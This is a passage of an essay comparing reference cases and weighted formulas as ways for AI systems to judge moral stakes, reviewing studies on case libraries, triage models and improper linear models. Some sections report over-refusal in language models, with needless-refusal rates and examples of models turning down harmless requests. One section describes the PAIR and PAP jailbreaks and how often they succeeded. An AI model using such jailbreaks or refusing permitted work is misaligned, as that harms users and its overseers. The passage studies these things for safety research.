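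Hooker and Kim would rather derive rules from the requirement that a person's reasons be consistent. Someone who steals a watch because he can get away with it must accept that everyone with the same reasons would steal one too. The shop would then lock up its watches, and nobody could get away with it. This test needs no agreed cases, but it determines only whether an action is permissible and doesn't measure the stakes. When several actions pass their tests, Hooker and Kim choose the one with the greatest expected utility, and they assume a function that measures it. They would still need a way to decide how much worse a death is than a day's discomfort.

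The remaining dispute is about what a machine should do when ethicists disagree. The Andersons think it shouldn't make decisions in such cases, which they expect to be rare because people agree more about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another. Agreement may be harder to find in hospitals. In *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues present an algorithm that advises on medical dilemmas. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* contrasts training such an algorithm with teaching a program to detect tumours, where pathologists can label each image as healthy or abnormal. Definite answers are much harder to obtain in ethics, so the team used cases that had gone before clinical ethics committees.

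Hooker and Kim object that a machine can't always stay out of a disagreement, because doing nothing is also a choice. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson explains that when duties are almost evenly balanced, he would let the machine pick either option once time runs out. That is reasonable if the machine has to act at once. If it has time to call someone, it also needs to know what the balanced duties are, because a near-tie justifies a phone call when two lives are at stake but not when only two small comforts are.

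## Precedents in the training and prompting of language models

GenEth could use a case only after an ethicist had scored it on every duty, but a language model can work from a written description. A hospital could paste its past decisions about infectious patients into a prompt, add the case of the man with tuberculosis, and ask which decision fits it best, without first agreeing on how to score liberty.

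The drawback is that nobody can inspect how a language model compares two texts. Truth-Teller listed the reasons it had paired, and MoralDM's published rules are explicit enough for a reader to find mistakes in them. A language model performs billions of arithmetic operations, none of which is labelled "trust" or "danger". It can write an explanation of its choice, but that explanation is more output from the same model and may omit whatever decided the answer. Researchers therefore judge these systems mostly by their results, and most of the results concern verdicts.

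### A library of cases for chatbots

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed a way to build a case library for deciding how a chatbot should reply to sensitive questions. They illustrated it with legal advice:

1. Collect seed cases. The team gathered 33 questions, many of them from a legal advice forum on Reddit.
2. Ask experts which features matter. Twenty lawyers and law students discussed the seed cases in six online workshops.
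3. Have a language model write variants that change one feature at a time.
4. Ask members of the public to judge possible replies and to correct badly written cases.

In one seed case, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of users sells their data and wants a legal strategy. The lawyers said the right kind of reply depends on factors such as where the company operates, what data it collects and whether children play the games. GPT-4 then wrote three versions of the question. In the first, the company's advertisers collect no data; in the second, they collect data but keep it to themselves; in the third, they share it with the company. Members of the public rate five types of reply to each version, from a refusal to a detailed answer with facts.

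In the second step, lawyers name the relevant features as they explain their choices. Experts also supplied the features for GenEth, but they did so when two cases conflicted. The third step produces a line of cases much like Jonsen's taxonomy, except that a program writes the cases.

The public also rates how likely each reply is to harm the person who asked, or others who ask the same thing. This is close to a rating of stakes, but it leaves out how severe the harm would be. A reply that might cost someone $20 and one that might bankrupt them could both score 4 out of 5. Feng and colleagues also suspect that cases make weak precedents when people don't care much about the outcome. That is reasonable for a library of verdicts, but a library for judging stakes would need those cases as examples of the lowest stakes.

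### Making past decisions binding

Chen and Zhang, who helped write the proposal, went on to test whether past decisions guide people and models better than written rules do. The two tasks in *Case Law Grounding* (2023) were to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, and to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5 as a particular group of people would.

For each new comment, their system retrieves the 15 most similar past ones. It turns every text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely two lists a and b point in the same direction:

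similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

A person or a language model (GPT-4 Turbo) then marks each retrieved case as a precedent or not applicable. The decisions in the precedents determine the answer. In the comparison condition, people and the model worked from the community's published guidelines, or from the instructions that the original toxicity raters received.

| Whose decisions the answers should match | Gain over written rules, people | Gain over written rules, language model |
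|---|---|---|
| Toxicity raters who had seen online abuse but not been its target | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
| Toxicity raters who had been its target | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |
| Moderators of r/Coronavirus | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| Moderators of r/Games | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| Moderators of r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 points (not significant) | 10.6 points (not significant) |

These are large gains in accuracy, though the samples were small. The human result for r/Coronavirus rests on a single batch of ten comments. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the moderators' decisions or the group's ratings. The past cases came from those same moderators and raters, so they contained information about local habits that the written rules lacked. The cases would also pass on any unfairness in the moderators' decisions, as past awards can when juries use them.

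The method could be circular, because Chen and Zhang count a case as a precedent if it supports a similar decision in the new one. Someone who had already made up his mind could pick the cases that agree with him. Chen and Zhang have some evidence against this. After choosing precedents, the human participants also gave their own answers, which did not have to follow the precedents. In four of the five groups, these free answers were not detectably more accurate than answers based on the rules, while answers bound by the precedents were significantly more accurate. The participants' choices of precedents therefore seem to have contained information that their own conclusions missed. Chen and Zhang could not run the same check on the language model, because the precedents would not all fit into one prompt.

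Showing an unsupervised agent earlier cases and leaving it free to decide may achieve little if it behaves as these people did. Binding it to the cases it selects also leaves a visible record of which decisions its answer came from. But the record does not explain why the agent thought those cases applied, because Chen and Zhang deliberately left that out to save labour.

The toxicity task is more relevant to stakes because it involves judging degree. A rating of 3 means little unless one knows how a group uses the scale. Posts the group has already rated show this, much as a modulus would for jurors. The model's gains of 21 and 24 points suggest that graded cases can help it use a shared scale. But the scale measures how offensive a post is, which may have little to do with how much depends on removing it.

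### Cases against a long rulebook

Developers can also use cases to train a model. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason through detailed safety rules before it answers. They feared that long rules encourage a model to match words instead of reasoning about the situation. A model may refuse to tell someone how to "eliminate" jobs at his company because the word sounds violent. It may also refuse to help a teacher who wants students to attack a simple website she hosts herself, because a rule forbids helping with cyberattacks.

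In their first experiment, Jin and colleagues changed only the prompt. They gave three open models either no safety instructions, a long policy covering twelve kinds of hazard, or a short policy with illustrative cases. The short policy included advice such as "reflect well on social norms and applicable law". The models were Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Deepthought-8B, which writes out intermediate reasoning.

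They then sent each model 313 harmful requests. When the requests were undisguised, the models given cases complied with at most one of them. The researchers also disguised the requests with two jailbreaks. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting a request to get past the first model's defences, and PAP adds a persuasive cover story to the request. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests with which each model complied.

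| Model and jailbreak | No instructions | Detailed rules | Short rules with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, PAIR | 44 | 78 | 72 |
| Llama 8B, PAP | 19 | 62 | 56 |
| Llama 70B, PAIR | 34 | 59 | 55 |
| Llama 70B, PAP | 39 | 51 | 39 |
| Deepthought, PAIR | 84 | 56 | 48 |
| Deepthought, PAP | 49 | 27 | 20 |

Cases worked better than detailed rules in every row. But in three of the four Llama rows, the models were safest with no instructions, and telling them to reason about safety made them much easier to trick. Only Deepthought clearly benefited from either prompt. Jin and colleagues also report that the detailed rules made all three models less helpful with harmless requests.

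Next they trained the two smaller models on 500 harmful requests with model answers. They trained one version of each model to refuse flatly, another to reason from the detailed rules, and a third to reason from the short rules and cases. They gave no special prompt afterwards, so any effect of the cases had to come from training. Under PAIR, Llama complied with 38% of harmful requests after training on the detailed rules and 30% after training on cases. Deepthought's rates were nearly the same, at 80% and 79%. Training on flat refusals lowered Deepthought's rate to 51% but made both models refuse many harmless requests too.

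### What the final method rewards

Jin and colleagues' final method, case-augmented deliberative alignment (CADA), replaces the model answers with trial and error. The model receives a harmful request together with the short rules and some relevant cases, and writes its reasoning and a reply. It then gets a reward r:

- −1 if it complies,
- 0 if it refuses without giving any reasoning,
- 1 if it refuses and gives some reasoning.

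Training adjusts the model to raise the average of r − 0.01 × D, where D measures how far its answers have drifted from those of the original model. (The researchers also subtract a running average from r, which makes learning steadier without changing its aim.)

They compared CADA with the original models and with two other ways of training on the same case-based reasoning. One was imitation, as in the previous experiment, and the other was preference training, which teaches a model to favour reasoned answers over flat refusals. The needless refusal rate is the percentage of 250 harmless requests that the model turned down.

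| | Llama 8B: complies under PAIR | Under PAP | Needless refusals | Deepthought: complies under PAIR | Under PAP | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.4 | 19.4 | 12.0 | 84.0 | 48.7 | 11.2 |
| Imitation | 30.5 | 12.2 | 14.8 | 78.6 | 31.1 | 13.4 |
| Preference training | 37.8 | 13.7 | 11.2 | 81.1 | 35.1 | 9.2 |
| CADA | 20.4 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 76.2 | 23.0 | 8.8 |

CADA has the best figure in every column, and the models' scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge barely changed. Its effect on needless refusals is small, about three requests out of 250 for Llama and six for Deepthought. PAIR attacks still succeeded against Deepthought about three times out of four.

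The fall in needless refusals is nevertheless surprising because all the training requests were harmful, so a model could have earned the full reward by refusing everything and adding a sentence of reasoning. Only the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged this.

It is much less clear that the cases caused the improvement. Jin and colleagues never tested the short rules without cases, so the short prompt may have done better because it was short. They say that long specifications may hurt the reasoning of weaker models. They also did not compare CADA with the same trial-and-error training on detailed rules. And the reward requires only that the model give some reasoning, which need not mention a case. The experiments are good evidence against giving small models a long rulebook, but rather weak evidence that precedents help.

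Jin and colleagues' examples of harmful requests are no evidence about stakes. They include a request for a free copy of a video game and one for an untraceable poison, and the model loses exactly one point for complying with either.

### Models as judges

The legal argument for precedents is older than these experiments. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a language model to a judge. Both have to apply general instructions to situations nobody foresaw, and both draw on patterns in past material, which is precedent for the judge and training data for the model. A bare principle such as "be helpful" leaves open what it requires in a new situation. Each decided case resolves some of that uncertainty, so people can clarify ambiguities as they arise instead of predicting them.

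Caputo does not want to replace principles with cases. He recommends a more careful interplay of the two, and draws on both Ronald Dworkin, who thought judges should read the law in the light of the principles that best justify it, and Sunstein's account of analogy. One reason for his caution is that several rules can fit the same precedents equally well, as both a narrow and a wide rule fitted Jill's first case. Judges then have to appeal to justice or policy, and they do so more often the less a new case resembles the old ones. For a model, this raises the question of whose idea of justice it should use. (Caputo wrote the essay in 2024 and has since begun working with the Washington researchers who developed case grounding, as he discloses.)

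His comparison fits a case library better than it fits training data. A precedent has authority because a court with the power to decide the matter decided it. Most training text has no such authority, and a pattern in it may be just a common prejudice. Chen and Zhang's library is a closer match because moderators had the power to remove those comments.

### Examples in the companies' own documents

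OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, combines general principles, firm rules and defaults with short worked examples (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Most examples pair a good reply with a bad one. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply supplies the plan, and the bad one first asks the user to justify the business ethically.

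Like Caputo, OpenAI compares this arrangement to a constitution with case law. But it prefers examples that are hard requests, close to the line between two kinds of reply, so they are not paradigm cases in Jonsen and Toulmin's sense. It also uses few examples and leaves wider coverage to separate tests. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe the document as changing when the company finds new cases that need a ruling.

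Examples close to the line are efficient for teaching verdicts because they leave the narrowest gap between the two answers, but they are a poor guide to stakes. Smoking kills a great many people, yet the tobacco example teaches a model to help without comment. A model that inferred from this example that little was at stake would be wrong.

The Model Spec treats stakes more directly in its guidance for agents, though it does so by listing considerations. These include avoiding irreversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the goal and reducing bad surprises, all of which the agent has to balance against finishing the job quickly. Like the principles of medical ethics, these considerations have no assigned weights.

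Anthropic relies more on judgement. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts clear rules with good judgement that a model can apply in context, and the accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, argues that a model copes better with new situations if it understands the reasons behind its instructions. The legal scholar Yuval Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution also contains "multiple examples for decisional choices". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic says it uses the constitution to generate training data, so the model may learn the text partly through invented cases.

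Anthropic reserves absolute prohibitions for some "especially high-stakes behaviors". Its staff have therefore already judged the stakes of these behaviours, and the model only needs to recognize them. In less serious situations, the model has to judge the stakes itself.

### Rating urgency with and without examples

Emergency departments offer a more direct test, because nurses grade every arriving patient by how soon they need care. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, had a language model grade patients on a five-level scale using vital signs, pain scores and a short description of the complaint. They compared the model's accuracy when it was given no examples, 40 graded examples, and the 40 graded examples most similar to the patient.

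| Source of patients | No examples | 40 examples | 40 most similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean hospital records | 52.0% | 51.8% | 71.8% |
| American hospital records | 56.8% | 56.3% | 67.8% |
| Cases from a triage handbook | 78.7% | 83.1% | 82.0% |

The Korean results deserve the most trust. Three experts had regraded those patients in hindsight, whereas the American grades were nurses' first impressions. The Korean examples also came from a different hospital than the test patients, so the model could not have gained just by copying one hospital's habits. Similar cases also made its mistakes smaller, reducing the mean squared error from 0.63 to 0.41.

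For real patients, then, choosing similar examples helped, while 40 examples chosen without regard to similarity had no effect. This is discouraging for the idea of judging stakes with one short, fixed list of paradigms. It isn't decisive, because Lee and colleagues did not choose the 40 as especially clear cases of each level, as a casuist would have.

The benefit also depended on the model. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, received five similar cases instead of 40. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 62% on the American records but fell from 60% to 55% on the Korean ones. When the researchers asked their main model to reason step by step as well as use similar cases, its accuracy on the Korean patients dropped from 72% to 61%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a gain of 20 points may not carry over to newer ones.

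Urgency is close to stakes but not the same, since a patient with a slow cancer can wait until Monday even though his life is at stake. The patients in the study also all fall under one kind of harm, which has an official scale and a handbook. The Texas jurors agreed well within one kind of harm too, but had trouble comparing an injury with a fraud.

Without reference cases, models seem to rate cases too close to the middle of such scales. *AcuityBench* (2026) reports that they often rated mild complaints as too urgent and missed some true emergencies. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the fewest urgent cases but exaggerated many mild ones, while GPT-5-mini exaggerated fewer mild cases but missed more urgent ones. An agent that exaggerates mild cases would interrupt people constantly, and one that misses urgent cases would fail to alert them when it mattered. Clear reference cases at both ends of the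 scale might help with either problem.

Researchers have also given a model reference cases for moral seriousness. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), a model graded acts from −2 to 2, guided by five examples. These were poisoning a neighbour's dog to make it suffer (−2), punching a friend in an argument (−1), drinking orange juice in the gym (0), returning a lost wallet (1), and running into a burning building to save a stranger (2). The model's grade matched the median of three human judges on 18 of the 20 acts that served as anchors in the study. This result alone doesn't show how much the examples contributed.

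The sign of each grade is roughly a verdict, but its size measures how wicked or admirable the act is, not how much is at stake. Reading the stakes from the size would put the dog level with the stranger in the fire, and the returned wallet level with the punch.

Reference cases may also correct one sort of error and leave another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of models that mark school essays, compared each model's marks with human marks on up to 100 essays and then shifted all the model's marks by the average difference. At a 600-point threshold, 56% of all essays had failed under the harshest inexpensive model but would have passed on the human marks. The shift cut this to 10%, but 16% then passed when they should have failed. Harshness is easy to correct because it affects every essay alike, but shifting the whole scale doesn't help when a model disagrees with people about which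 essay is better. Similarly, it would be easy to correct a model that overrated every danger by the same amount, but not one that ranked a lie above an infection.

None of these studies tests whether reference cases help a model compare stakes across different kinds of harm, and there seems to be no published experiment that does. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) has a suitable design, in which a model sees a good example, a bad one, one of each, or an example from another category before it grades answers. To study stakes, researchers could show a model a grave lie, a trivial infection, both or neither, then ask it to rate the doctor's lie and the wandering patient, and check whether its ranking of the two stayed the same.

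## Reference cases compared with explicit weighting

Until someone runs such an experiment, the choice between reference cases and a weighting function has to rest on worked examples and research into related judgements. These suggest that reference cases make it easier to tell which of two very different situations has more at stake. A weighting function works better when situations differ in how many people they affect or how likely the harm is.

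### Three problems before dawn

Suppose a clinic has a software agent check its records overnight. One doctor is on call, and she may have time for only one problem before morning. The agent finds that a patient is due to receive ten times the right dose of a heart drug at dawn, that someone has emailed another patient's test result to his employer, and that the clinic has charged a third patient for a scan she never had. The agent scores each problem from 0 to 10 on health, privacy and money.

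| Problem | Health | Privacy | Money | Total, weights 1, 1, 1 | Total, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose error | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Disclosure | 2 | 8 | 1 | 11 | 3.0 |
| Billing mistake | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

With equal weights, the agent sends the doctor to the email first, because the disclosure scores under all three headings and the dose error under only one.

A settled case shows that this is wrong. A nurse sees one colleague about to inject a tenfold overdose and another about to fax a patient's test result to his employer, and she can stop only one of them. Everyone would agree that she should stop the injection and that more is at stake there. The clinic's problem is, if anything, clearer, because its email has already gone out and the doctor can prevent only part of the harm that the 8 for privacy represents.

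Let h, p and m be the weights on health, privacy and money. The dose error must have the higher total, so 9h > 2h + 8p + m, or 7h > 8p + m. If privacy and money have the same weight, the weight on health must be more than 9/7 of that weight, or about 1.3 times as much. Setting all three weights equal fails this test, while weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 pass it easily.

Like the inequalities that GenEth's cases imply, this one leaves a wide range of weights open. Suppose the agent must compare a dose error that would cause a week of severe nausea, with scores of (3, 0, 0), and an email that tells an employer about a patient's depression, with scores of (0, 8, 0). If health counts twice as much as privacy, the email comes first by 8 to 6. If it counts three times as much, the nausea comes first by 9 to 8. The nurse's case is compatible with both weightings, and no other settled case seems to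 rule either out, because sensible people disagree about which harm should come first.

The weights that passed the test also contain a worse mistake that is harder to see. They score the fatal overdose less than twice as high as the disclosure. Suppose the agent knows that the nurses who give the drug catch half of such errors. If halving the chance of harm halves the score, the dose error drops to 2.7 and the email, at 3.0, ranks first again.

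Few people would accept this, and most would still put the overdose first if the patient had only a one-in-ten chance of receiving it. No set of positive weights can produce that ranking, because at one in ten the dose error's total is 0.9h, while the disclosure gets 2h from its health score alone. The problem is the scores, since it is hard to rate the distress of a leaked test result as hundreds of times less serious than a death on a scale from 0 to 10. If the clinic cut the disclosure's health score from 2 to 0.01, a health weight slightly more than ten times the others would put the overdose first.

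So a single reference case corrected the order, but it took a case with a probability in it to expose the bad scale.

### When features interact

A weighted sum assumes that each feature adds the same amount whatever else is present. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacks that assumption in moral argument, as Brown (2020) explains in *The Significance of Value Additivity*. James Rachels had compared two men who each set out to drown a young cousin. One holds him under, while the other finds him already drowning and watches. Neither man seems worse, so Rachels concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally in euthanasia either. Kagan objects that this follows only if the distinction adds the same amount in every setting.

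Facts can also interact in a clinic. Leaving a patient's penicillin allergy off his record is a minor fault as long as nobody prescribes him penicillin. The drug is harmless to most people, but prescribing it to this patient could kill him. An agent that gave each fact one point would score his case 2, below a billing mistake with three trivial aspects. One stored case of a patient who died this way would alert the agent to the combination.

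Brown replies that additivity, properly defined, rules out much less than philosophers think. His example is Kant's view that happiness makes things better when the person is virtuous and worse when he is vicious. No fixed value for happiness can reproduce this. But Brown shows that the sums can come out right if the parts don't overlap, and he gets such parts from "either-or" statements. Suppose the four kinds of person in the table are worth 10, 2, 0 and −6. These numbers are not Brown's, but his definition allows the following values for the parts:

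| | Vicious or unhappy | Vicious or happy | Virtuous or happy | Virtuous or unhappy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | – | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | −8 | – | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Vicious and unhappy | −8 | 0 | – | 8 | 0 |
| Vicious and happy | −8 | 0 | 2 | – | −6 |

Each person gets the value of every statement that is true of him, and the totals agree with Kant.

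This preserves additivity in principle, but it doesn't help the clinic much. Valuing four kinds of person took four numbers. Ten yes-or-no features would produce 1,024 combinations and require as many numbers, so the formula would amount to a judgement on every possible case. A short weighted sum saves work only if most interactions are small enough to ignore. A case library relies on a similar assumption, since it covers only the combinations that someone has stored, and particularists would add that even these may not carry over to new cases.

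### Crude formulas against experts

There is good evidence that interactions are often small enough to ignore. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Dawes reviewed studies that compared people's predictions with those of formulas. He was most interested in "improper" formulas, whose weights nobody had optimized. He and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, put every variable on a common scale, so that a test scored in the hundreds would not outweigh a grade average with a maximum of 4. They made sure that each variable counted in the right direction, then chose the weights at random or made them all equal.

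The table gives the correlation between each kind of prediction and the outcome.

| What people tried to predict | Judges | Formula fitted to the judges' answers | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
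| Professors' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every study. The 0.19 comes from only 23 students, but the pattern holds without it. In the study of psychiatric patients, only 5 of the 29 psychologists did better than equal weights. According to Daniel Kahneman's summary of later research, quoted in *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013), equal weights are often better than even weights fitted to past data.

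The ellipses bear on Kagan's objection. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value based on its size, eccentricity and greyness, using the formula ij + jk + ik. Every term in the formula is an interaction, yet a plain sum of the three features almost reproduced it. Dawes explains that sums work well when more of each feature always goes with more of the outcome, whatever the other features are. Happiness breaks this condition on Kant's view, but the allergy and the prescription meet it. A sum would therefore correctly rank the patient who has both above a patient who has one, although it would place him far too close to the others.

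Dawes thinks experts are good at noticing what matters but bad at combining it into an overall judgement. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated several features of each and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the doctors' ratings of the features did predict survival. This is a reason to worry about judging stakes by asking which paradigm a whole case resembles, since that is also an overall judgement.

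### Why the clinic is a harder test

Standardizing the scores of the agent's three problems before adding them, as Dawes recommends, doesn't fix equal weights in the clinic. The disclosure still comes first, at 0.52, and the dose error, at −0.25, ranks barely above the billing mistake, at −0.27. Three problems are too few to standardize on, and a year's records would be better, but there is also a more general reason to expect trouble with equal weights.

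Equal weights usually do well because similar formulas give similar rankings. If X and Y are uncorrelated standardized variables, Dawes notes, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 with each other even though their weights are reversed. If X and Y have a correlation of r, the figure becomes

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r).

The correlation between the two formulas' scores falls to 0.50 at r = −0.5 and to zero at r = −0.8. Dawes limits his claim to variables that are not negatively correlated, but an agent choosing which problem to address first will often face considerations that are. It can set aside any problem that is no worse than another in any respect and less bad in at least one, and the problems that remain are bad in different ways. In the clinic, each of the three problems scores highest on a different consideration.

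A good correlation can also hide a disastrous mistake. Remus and Jenicke criticized Dawes for ignoring how serious each error is. He replied that they had named no consequences that would change his conclusion, and that most choices only require picking the best of several options. That reply was reasonable for graduate admissions, but in a clinic, a formula could rank 999 minor problems perfectly, put one fatal overdose last, and still correlate very well with the correct ranking.

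A formula for stakes also can't be checked against an outcome, as a prediction of a student's grades can, because nobody will ever observe how much a disclosure really mattered. Dawes would use a formula anyway, citing a dispute in Denver over what bullets the police should carry. The psychologists Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what mattered, and the answers were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal and found a bullet that all sides accepted.

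The weights contributed less to this success than it seems. The new bullet was better than the old one on all three counts, so any positive weights would have ranked it higher. Weights mattered only for choosing among the eight bullets that no other bullet beat outright. Separating the questions probably helped most, because the two sides had been arguing about whole bullets.

### Harms with no common unit

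Some people reject weights because they think health, privacy and money have no common unit. Chang, in *Introduction*, which opens a collection on incommensurable values, replies that comparison doesn't need one. It may be hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, her name for a very bad painter, although both comparisons are between a composer and a visual artist. Chang calls the second comparison "nominal-notable" because it is between a very poor example of one kind of thing and an outstanding example of another.

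The nurse's choice is easy for a similar reason, since a fatal overdose is about as grave as a harm to health can be. The best argument for starting with paradigms is that cases like these are easy to judge.

Comparison with reference cases gives only a ranking, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* mentions the view that oatmeal may be clearly better than cereal for breakfast even though nobody can say how much better. A ranking is enough to choose a breakfast, but it was not enough for the half-likely overdose.

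Chang's argument also leaves the middle of the range difficult. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) imagines someone who judges that a career in law is neither better nor worse than one in philosophy. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $1,000 for the lawyer would make law better, but it doesn't seem to. Similarly, someone who thinks that neither the week of nausea nor the email about depression is worse than the other would probably not change her mind if the nausea ended an hour sooner.

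Chang concludes that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. To show that they are comparable, she imagines Michelangelo becoming slightly less creative, one step at a time, until he is as bad as Talentlessi. She argues that no small step could make him impossible to compare with Mozart, so if Mozart can be compared with Talentlessi, Mozart can also be compared with Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, asks whether this argument is a version of the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else. Some other philosophers think that one option in a hard case is better but we can't tell which. Others think that "better" is too vague to settle such cases.

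Whichever is right, a weighted sum cannot represent the difficulty, because it always ranks one problem higher or gives an exact tie that the smallest change would break. An agent that works from cases can leave two problems unranked when no settled case separates them, and let the doctor start with whichever is quicker to fix.

### Forty thousand small losses

Suppose the billing mistake affects 40,000 patients, who have each paid $30 too much. A library may contain a case with one victim and another with a hundred, but it is unlikely to have one for every number, and Horty's result model can't weigh a larger group against a smaller loss. Multiplying the number of people by the loss to each person can. Chang otherwise resists the idea that comparing means calculating, but agrees that calculation is the right method when the number of lives saved is what matters, so that saving four lives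 is twice as good as saving two.

Multiplying a score by 40,000 makes sense only if a score of 10 means twice as much as a score of 5. Brown similarly argues that adding scores requires a scale with a real zero, on which one value can be twice another.

Even with such a scale, the result can be hard to believe. If one overcharge scored just 0.01 for money, the 40,000 overcharges would score 400, or 80 after multiplying by the weight of 0.2, compared with 5.4 for the fatal overdose. Many people would deny that any number of $30 losses can outweigh a life. Others would point out that every health service declines some life-saving treatments to keep costs down for everybody else, and no settled case resolves the disagreement.

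The agent doesn't have to decide either, at least tonight. The clinic can refund the money as easily in the morning as at 3 a.m., so it matters very little whether the doctor deals with it first. If the mistake would close 40,000 bank accounts at midnight, the agent would have to decide.

### Setting up, running and checking

A clinic that uses reference cases still has to specify trade-offs in advance. With three considerations, a formula needs two exchange rates, such as health for privacy and privacy for money. Three separate sets of reference cases likewise need at least two pairs to link them, like the nurse's overdose and fax. The advantage of a pair is that people only have to agree on which case is worse, whereas someone has to defend the number in an exchange rate. The disadvantage is that each pair only rules out some of the possible rates.

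According to Dawes, weights fitted to data do better than equal weights on new cases only when there are at least 15 to 20 observations for each variable. Fitting weights for health, privacy and money would therefore take at least 45 to 60 problems whose right answers someone already knows.

A formula takes far less computation. The agent needs nine multiplications and six additions for its three problems. Comparing each problem with a library of 1,000 cases would take 3,000 comparisons, and having a language model read the 15 nearest cases for each would take 45 readings. The difference is unlikely to matter for three problems a night, though it might for an agent that checks thousands of records an hour. With either method, the agent must first notice that the dose is ten times too high, which may well be the hardest part.

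Reference cases handle unforeseen situations better than explicit weighting does, provided the library of cases is varied. Suppose the agent finds that a freezer of patients' embryos is warming up. The formula has no category for the loss of embryos, so the freezer scores 0 for health, 0 for privacy and a little for money, and the agent ranks it last without any sign that something is wrong. If the library includes the dying man's frozen sperm, the agent may recognize an irreversible loss. But it might instead match the freezer with a broken refrigerator full of flu vaccine that the clinic can replace within days.

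The psychologists Bennis, Medin and Bartels argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Calculation and Moral Rules* (2010) that weighing costs and benefits is clearly the best method only in the narrow circumstances where people can foresee the consequences. Elsewhere, following a moral rule may lead to better results. The email's 8 for privacy looks precise, but it depends on the agent's guess about whether the employer will read the result, understand it and act on it. A rule such as "tell the patient at once" doesn't require that guess. This supports rules more than analogy, because anyone who compares the email with an earlier leak also has to guess how similar the consequences will be.

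Formulas are more consistent than comparisons with cases. The same scores always produce the same total, and if one problem outranks a second and the second outranks a third, the first also outranks the third. Comparisons with cases guarantee neither, and the jurors who saw an injury next to a fraud show how much a judgement can depend on which cases are considered together. But a formula also repeats its mistakes. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, it would rank the disclosure above a 50% chance of a fatal overdose every time.

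Both methods can leave a record that people can inspect. The clinic's manager can recalculate 5.4 and 3.0 and see that health had three times the weight of privacy, but she can't tell from the total why someone gave the disclosure an 8. If the agent cites the nurse's overdose and fax instead, a patient with no training can object that a fax to an empty office is different from an email. With either record, the agent may still have misread the situation.

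### Using cases and weights together

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to test a formula against cases. The clinic could keep a list of settled pairs, including the nurse's choice and the one-in-ten overdose, and check every new set of weights and scores against it. This would have caught both mistakes in the original example, and it requires far fewer cases than a library meant to cover everything.

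Studying a formula's errors might also keep useful formulas in use. Dawes describes a statistical rule that had diagnosed psychiatric patients better than clinicians did, but a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using it because it made obvious errors. Staff could have collected those errors and looked for what the rule was missing.

The danger is that people will overrule the formula whenever a case moves them. Dawes warns that when a university admits a low-scoring applicant for a special talent, it automatically rejects a higher-scoring one, who might have had an equally impressive talent if anyone had looked. The clinic should therefore turn each correction into a rule that applies to everybody, such as "any error that could kill someone before morning goes first".

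Cases can also set the scales. The clinic could describe two leaks, one of which most people would consider ten times as bad as the other, and give the worse one ten times the score, rather than just asking for a privacy score from 0 to 10. This would provide the modulus that the Texas jurors lacked, and would have prevented the disclosure from getting 2 points for distress on a scale where death gets 9.

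A third combination derives the weights from experts' judgements of whole cases. The clinic could ask experienced nurses to rate 60 past problems, find the weights that best reproduce their ratings, and give those weights to the agent. Dawes calls this bootstrapping. In all five studies in the table, the fitted formula did better than the judges it was fitted to, probably because it applied their policy without their lapses.

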